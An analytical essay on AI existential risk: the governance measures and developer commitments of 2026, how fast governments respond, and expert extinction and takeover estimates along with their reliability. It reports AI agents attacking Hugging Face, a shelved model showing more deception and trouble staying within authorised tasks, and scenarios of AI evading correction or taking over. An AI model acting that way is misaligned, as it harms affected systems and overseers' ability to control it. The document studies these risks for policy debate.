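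Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the months are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. A 32% chance of being caught also means that 68% of attempts to cheat would go undetected, which few governments would accept if they thought the result might be extinction. Still, growth in computing power could plausibly limit how long a treaty lasts, which is a problem for the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China. An agreement that also restricted new chips should last longer.

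### What the law could stop in December 2026

Neither country had agreed to a pause by December 2026. To stop a dangerous training run, an authority would have to know about it, have the power to order a halt, and use that power before the run finished.

| Measure | Status | Could it stop a training run? | How quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Only indirectly, through fines and limits on sales | Probably months |
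| White House Accord | Voluntary | Only if the company itself chose to stop | No set time |
| American review before release | Voluntary | No, it applies to finished models | Before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | Yes, if it became law | Not until Congress acts |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is serious but perhaps small compared with the value of developing advanced AI before its competitors. A company that lost access to European customers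 could still train models in the United States.

The Commission has not moved quickly either. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, about five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers doubt the law covers such cases, because it exempts research.

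The American measures are newer and weaker. The Trump administration began with a hands-off policy meant to beat China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In June 2026, however, President Trump created a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. Seventeen months earlier, he had revoked an order by President Biden that placed requirements on developers, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A review before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or the developer's internal use.

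On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they later agreed on.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
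| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The controls are meant to keep AI from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so they address the kind of failure that occurred in July. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five commitments requires a company to stop training if an auditor finds a problem.

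The accord could become stronger. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and the White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The president's own statements point both ways. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", Reuters reported, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*

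Of these measures, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would directly prohibit the dangerous work. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Either law would apply only in the United States, so it might put the country in the position of Gan's leader that pauses alone.

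### What the developers did

AI companies can stop their own training runs without waiting for a law, and in 2026 they took some steps in that direction. On July 28, employees of leading AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The letter had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

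Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many people could sign because this request was modest enough even for those who thought a slowdown premature. Still, one count put the share of employees who signed at only about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of MIRI thought that the letter played down the danger, and that a promise to "strengthen oversight" did nothing to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

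The letter says that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. That fits Conitzer's game, but it is also a convenient belief for a company. If companies instead agree to limit what they develop, they may break competition law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, mentioned this problem, which is one reason the companies want government help.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for slower progress (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the AI of that time was too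 weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, so the plan differs from the pauses in Gan's model.

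The political scientist Dave Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry should not decide how to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. A common speed limit could help Anthropic keep its lead. That is a reason for someone else to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit is unnecessary. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who had less to gain from preserving Anthropic's lead, responded favourably to the proposal.

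By November, Anthropic had begun working with the outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company would have to make that judgment itself while its competitors continued.

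OpenAI has twice held back its own models. Altman said the company paused its model training after the July attack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

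These decisions count against a strict version of premise 3, since a company slowed down when it saw danger signs, though no law required it to. But both slowdowns seem to have been short. Altman gave no length for the training pause, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model for its own research, where an intelligence explosion would begin. OpenAI has shown that it will accept a delay of weeks or a few months, a much smaller sacrifice than the year-long pause in Gan's example.

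### Would warnings bring a response in time?

People react to danger, so support for controlling AI should grow as AI becomes more alarming. Forecasts of catastrophe often leave this out by holding governance fixed while AI improves. Events since 2025 support this objection. An American government that had favoured a hands-off approach set up voluntary reviews, persuaded companies to hire auditors and established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz reports that the July letter made Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading pessimist and the lead author of *AI 2027*, substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely.

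Whether governance keeps up depends on how people respond to warnings, so forecasters have to estimate the probability that it fails rather than assume failure as the default. The usual reply is that the response would be too slow. Lawmaking can take years, and a rapid takeoff might take only months. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the Act's powers over general-purpose models more than five years later.

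Governments and companies can act faster than that without new laws. The table counts days from July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as before, it would make as much progress in those days as it used to make in the time shown in the last column.

| Event | Days after disclosure | Progress at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Employees publish their letter | 7 | 10 weeks |
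| Amodei calls for slower progress | 53 | 1.5 years |
| Companies sign the White House Accord | 70 | 1.9 years |
| Deadline for hiring auditors | 163 | 4.5 years |
| Deadline for minimum internal standards | 194 | 5.3 years |

Not all of these were reactions to the attack, and the employees had probably begun their letter before it. But even a fairly quick political response took ten weeks to produce a voluntary agreement and will take more than five months to put auditors in place. That might be soon enough at today's pace of AI progress, but during a rapid takeoff the auditors would be inspecting systems several generations newer than the ones that caused the alarm.

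A worse incident would probably bring a faster response, especially if the authorities already had the necessary power. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, American regulators grounded the aircraft within three days, because they didn't need a new law. But they had left it flying for more than four months after the first crash. Slowing AI development, unlike grounding an aircraft, could also give a foreign rival a decisive lead.

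Money will also make a slowdown harder. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so an order to stop training could wipe out a large part of many people's savings. Political leaders might hesitate to give that order based on test results that few people understood. As AI became more dangerous, the economy would also come to rely on it more, so stopping would cost more.

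The reply that laws are too slow is therefore strongest for a takeoff that happens quickly inside one or two companies. If AI becomes dangerous over several years, with public failures along the way, governments have time to turn voluntary commitments into law. If it becomes dangerous within months, they can use only the powers and inspectors they already have. Evaluators inside the companies could remove much of the delay by detecting an acceleration as it began, but someone outside the companies would still need the authority to act on their reports.

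## How likely do researchers think an existential catastrophe is?

AI researchers have estimated the chance of human extinction for years, but few people outside the field paid attention until September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post then drew over 110 million views within days. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought that safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate given the competitive pressure on them, and that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

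A day later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

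Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit on September 9. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes a "meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave no percentage in that sentence, and loss of control covers more outcomes than extinction. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports his estimate without a time span.

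Some people suspected that the figures were marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But Christiano gave comparable figures in 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI. Coxon, who was leaving the industry, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan is also hard to explain as marketing.

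Others in the industry decline to give a figure. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said the risk of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess, according to Fortune (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that four leading AI companies could not say how large the danger was at a New York City Council hearing in October, while former insiders warned that people would probably lose control of AI.

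Estimates also change as people repeat them. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, turned Hubinger's "more than 10%" into "10%" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which does not appear in the post that other outlets quote. If Hubinger had meant 10% without proper safeguards and thought such safeguards likely, his overall estimate would have been well below 10%.

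### The 70% figure

The highest estimate from that month came from Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who reportedly put the chance of catastrophe within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The figure is known only from secondary reports. One of these, Mathrubhumi's Malayalam-language article *Humans could face extinction within three years* (2026), refers to extinction in its headline, but without Williams's original wording it is unclear exactly which outcome he meant or how strong regulation would have to be to meet his condition.

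Williams's condition, no regulation or slowdown, is close to premise 3, that nobody slows development. Someone who accepted his 70% and gave that condition a 50% chance would get 35 percentage points of overall risk from it, plus any risk that remained if people did slow down.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* and another former OpenAI researcher, has also said 70%, so the two estimates are easy to confuse. His figure was for "all humans dead or something similarly bad", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*. He gave no deadline or condition in the remark quoted there.

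MIRI also makes a conditional claim, though without a percentage, that superintelligence would lead to extinction if it were built with current methods. The claim would not apply if a government permitted superintelligence only after a breakthrough in alignment.

### One researcher, seven numbers

In November 2026 Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto and then an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Within about a week, different headlines gave his estimate as 10%, 20% and 50%. Each is a fair report of something he said. The table compares them with what he told another podcast in April 2023, which Fortune (2023) reported.

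| Date | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover with many or most people dead | None stated | None stated | 10% to 20% |
| April 2023 | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Human-level AI exists | Up to about 50% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | No slowdown | About 33% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | About 10% |
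| November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed without precautions | Well over 10% |
| November 2026 | Misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | 1 year | None stated | About 20% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | Companies take no proactive steps | About 50% |

The 10% and 33% come from the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where his words for the first were "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was choosing between orders of magnitude, so reading the figure as a measured 10% makes it too precise. The 20% comes from the lectures, as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*. It is consistent with the lower 10% because it includes collateral damage from events short of a takeover. In the same lectures he compared the chance of a takeover on the fastest possible path to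 a coin flip. The three-year span comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), not from the quotation itself.

Christiano defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and where a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the transition. So his 10% is an estimate of permanent loss of control, and his estimate of extinction within a year must be lower.

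The biggest change in Christiano's estimate since 2023 is its time span. In 2023 he estimated 10% to 20% with no deadline, and in 2026 he put the risk of AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10%. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and to METR's findings about Anthropic's progress. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

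Geoffrey Hinton's figures also vary, and quoting only one can make him sound either moderately or extremely worried. MIRI quotes him calling a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Axios gives his estimate as 10% to 20%. In September 2026 he called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

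### What surveys and interviews found

Surveys are a better guide to what the field believes than the views of famous individuals, who may not be typical. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The answers are three years old and predate all the AI agents involved in the incidents of 2026.

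A much smaller survey in February 2026 covered 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were about to attend a summit. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

That survey question asked for the chance of extinction or disempowerment from any cause and did not mention AI. One respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% and added a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.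 Some of the 25% may therefore come from outcomes that do not involve AI or are not existential catastrophes.

People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in expected dates would therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25 squared).

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025, asking for reasons instead of percentages. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees' most common concerns were concentration of power and progress that accelerates out of public view. Seventeen expected companies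 or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves.

The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers have better evidence because they see unreleased systems, but people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are also more likely to join those companies. The interviews don't show which of these explains the difference. The "20 of 25" figure also doesn't mean that 80% of researchers expect a catastrophe, because a risk can be severe and urgent at a probability of 5%.

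A University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers gives a very different impression, as few respondents mentioned existential risk when answering an open question. But an open question measures what comes to mind first, so a researcher who thinks that extinction has a 5% chance and that disinformation is already happening might write only about disinformation.

### Forecasting tournaments

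Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by having people explain their estimates and argue with one another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with subject experts and superforecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Among participants who gave a figure above zero, the 5th percentile was roughly one in a million and the 95th was 37%. A group with a median of a few percent can therefore include both people who consider the danger negligible and people who put it above one in three.

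Superforecasters know how to avoid overconfidence, and many alarming predictions have failed, so their low figures deserve some weight. But Todd found that they have been especially likely to underestimate recent AI progress, which makes their doubts about premises 1 and 2 less persuasive. Their doubts about premises 4 and 5 are less affected, because someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve may still be right that people will keep control of it.

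### The estimates side by side

The estimates below are grouped by outcome. Comparing them down the "Estimate" column alone would be a mistake.

| Who and when | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | All humans killed by AI | 10 years | None stated | More than 10% |
| Nanda, September 2026 | Extinction from AI | None stated | None stated | At least 10% |
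| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | 0.38% (median) |
| Williams, September 2026 (secondary reports) | Apparently extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Kokotajlo | Extinction or something similarly bad | None stated | None stated | 70% |
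| 2,778 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None stated | None | 5% (median) |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | None | 25% (median) |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | 10 years | None stated | About 35% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | About 10% |

Differences in time span are the easiest to adjust for. If the risk were the same every year, then

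*annual risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1/years)*

If the risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 1% a year, and a 25% risk by 2100 would be about 0.4% a year. Christiano's 10% for a single year is much higher than either. But nobody quoted here believes the risk is constant. People who fear an intelligence explosion expect most of the danger in the few years around it, so averaging a long-range estimate over the century understates how worried they are about the next few years.

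Estimating the risk of extinction from the risk of an AI takeover requires judging how likely a takeover is to lead to extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks extinction would be about 25% likely in the three centuries after a takeover. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction. Shlegeris and Hubinger may therefore nearly agree about extinction, even though their figures of 35% and "more than 10%" look very different.

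### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of a field is very worried and that worried researchers are three times as likely to respond. They would make up 43% of respondents. The 59 safety leaders were also a selected group. They had chosen to work on existential risk, the organisers had invited them, and they had agreed to publish their answers.

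One critic of that survey estimated that the invited circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that the organisers had recommended memos arguing for certain priorities to respondents before they answered. An organiser replied that many respondents probably answered before reading the memos. The complaint about the memos applies mostly to the questions about priorities, but the choice of whom to invite affects every figure. The 25% is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, though it is good evidence of the views within that circle.

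Field and colleagues had a similar problem. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. They also asked for people likely to disagree, but researchers who consider the subject silly would rarely show up in such a sample.

Selection can also make concern look lower than it is, because the most worried employees may resign, as Coxon did, and those who stay may own shares in the company. Averages also leave out sceptics who refuse to use numbers. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, for example, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible" and objects to sweeping claims made with unwarranted certainty, but he gives no probability.

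The effect of wording is clearest in the 2023 survey, because AI Impacts gave different versions of the question to different respondents. The median was 5% when the question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances, and 10% when it was about the same outcome caused by *human inability to control* advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. So large a difference suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and produced one when asked.

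In a January 2024 Scientific American article, critics objected that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern. The survey did show that a large minority of them do not dismiss the possibility, which was worth knowing, but it did not establish that the risk is 5%. The more specific version of the question produced a higher estimate, so vagueness does not seem to have inflated the headline figure.

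*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual term for MIRI's point that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and keep running. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them, and those who find the first few arguments weak may stop there. Overall, 78% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who had not heard of instrumental convergence.

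### What the worried and the unworried disagree about

In a project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, to discuss why they disagreed. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other despite long discussion, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main cause of the disagreement.

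The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. This outcome is broader than an existential catastrophe, which partly explains the narrower gap. Still, the forecasts suggest that many sceptics doubt that AI will cause a disaster this century more than they doubt that it ever could, so they find the argument's premises about speed the weakest.

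*Why They Disagree* (December 2025) used several language models to break down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast into claims about definitions, facts, causes and moral values. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over a causal question, whether the behaviour of a complex system comes from its design or emerges in ways its designers cannot foresee. They showed no significant disagreement about moral values.

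| Causal step | Someone who stresses design | Someone who stresses emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces the AI's aims | Engineers can choose them closely enough | Training may produce aims nobody chose |
| Tests reveal faults | Serious faults will usually appear early | The worst may appear only when the AI is very capable |
| Developers respond to faults | They can correct the system as they would other technology | A capable system may evade or resist correction |

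The table applies the distinction to the arguments about loss of control. Someone in the middle column can accept rapid takeoff and still reject premise 4. Someone in the right-hand column would worry even if progress were slow. The study does not show how common each view is among researchers, because podcast guests are a small group of people willing to speak publicly, and using language models to break up an argument can oversimplify it.

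The AI incidents of 2026 have not settled this disagreement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved in ways their developers had not foreseen, which supports the emphasis on emergence. But people discovered the attack and tightened their controls, which is how engineers expect to make a technology safe. A decisive test would involve a system that could escape correction, and by then it might be too late to learn from the result. In the 2024 project, even one of the most informative short-term questions participants found was expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them.

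## Can such uncertain forecasts justify confidence or action?

After long discussion, informed people still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at anywhere from 0.12% to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any such number, because a government must justify its policies to the people they burden and can't do that with a probability nobody can explain. They don't claim that the risk is zero or that researchers should stop forecasting it.

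### Where could a probability come from?

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a set of comparable cases that statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that none of these shows whether people can build superintelligence or keep control of it. Data about AI don't help much either. As titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems people fear.

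A well-tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI, companies and governments will behave. Growth models of AI research come closest, but they leave out whether people would lose control of AI.

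That leaves personal judgement, which we reasonably trust when a forecaster has a good record. But a good record on elections wouldn't make someone's forecast of an alien landing credible, and nobody can build a record on human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster can score well overall and still greatly overestimate rare risks. They compare a forecaster who always gives an event's true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000-fold. But if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, few are below 1%, so the two forecasters' average scores are almost identical. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

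This figure overstates the difficulty, because it assumes the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Testing only rare events would be even quicker. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers. If 1% is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, so if none does, the estimates were probably too high. Such a test could therefore detect overestimates of rare dangers in principle, but skill at judging 300 other dangers might not carry over to AI.

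### Does explosive growth need stronger evidence?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection to the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such growth is so implausible to begin with that only very strong evidence could make it credible. Showing that it is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it, would not be enough.

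One of his examples is world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and a 2019 United Nations projection has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Research also tends to slow down as researchers use up the easier ideas. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

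Another of Thorstad's examples, chip research, partly supports the other side. Its productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at about the same exponential rate because the industry put far more money and people into research. Automated AI researchers could similarly supply extra effort, so ideas getting harder to find does not settle the question.

Thorstad's argument is strongest against the claim that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. He separates that claim from weaker ones about economic growth, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Even a tenfold speed-up lasting a year or two could be dangerous, and this much smaller claim needs less evidence.

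### How five uncertain premises combine

The chance that all five premises of the argument hold is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Chance of each premise | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

Someone who gives each premise 90% and someone who gives each 50% both doubt every premise, but the first person's probability for the conclusion is 19 times the second's. For the whole argument to be more likely than not, the premises must average about 87%. The conditional claim assumes rapid takeoff and the absence of governance, so the last two premises need only about 71% each.

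Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also make the risk look too small. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is the kind of technology for which each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, and a 50% chance that it is the kind for which each has only a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five figures gives about 3%. But the chance that all five are true is about 30%, because if the first is true, the others probably are too. The correct method is to multiply the chance of each premise given that the earlier ones are true. Those chances are 50% for the first premise, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the rest.

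A low estimate for one chain of events also leaves out the risk from others. If a loss of control, a seizure of power and an engineered pandemic were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

A combined forecast also depends on how the estimates are averaged. If three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the ordinary average is 10.4%, but the geometric mean, which gives high values less influence, is 1.4%. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that ordinary averages mislead when uncertain probabilities span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. For many decisions, though, the ordinary average is the right one. If each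 of the three experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is 10.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the 30% estimate is correct.

### Precise models built on guesses

Weak evidence can be hard to see in a detailed model, as in Forethought's simulation of a software-driven intelligence explosion. One input, an estimate of how far AI could surpass the human brain at learning, rests partly on the assumption that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might make it 3 to 30 times as efficient. A reader asked why the answer couldn't be 300 times or 3 million, since the known laws of physics barely limit it. The author agreed that this part was especially ungrounded and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed. Some of the estimates were guesses by people with relevant expertise. The reader feared that the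 paper's length and technical detail would make the forecast look better supported than it was.

The author replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that writing it out lets critics change an assumption and see what follows. Without the mathematics, the forecast would depend on the same guesses, but they would be harder to find. False precision also does not always make a forecast more alarming. The author accepted that a wider range for this input would put more probability on a really dramatic explosion.

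### Does uncertainty favour a low estimate?

If nobody can estimate the risk, an estimate of zero has no better support than one of 70%. A reader used this point against Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. The reader asked how they could be so confident about restrictions, and whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high.

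Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That rule is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. Waiting for proof is also a choice, and a government that waits may be unable to reverse the results.

Another reply is that decisions make subjective probabilities unavoidable. In the simplest case, a policy is worthwhile when

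*reduction in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the policy*

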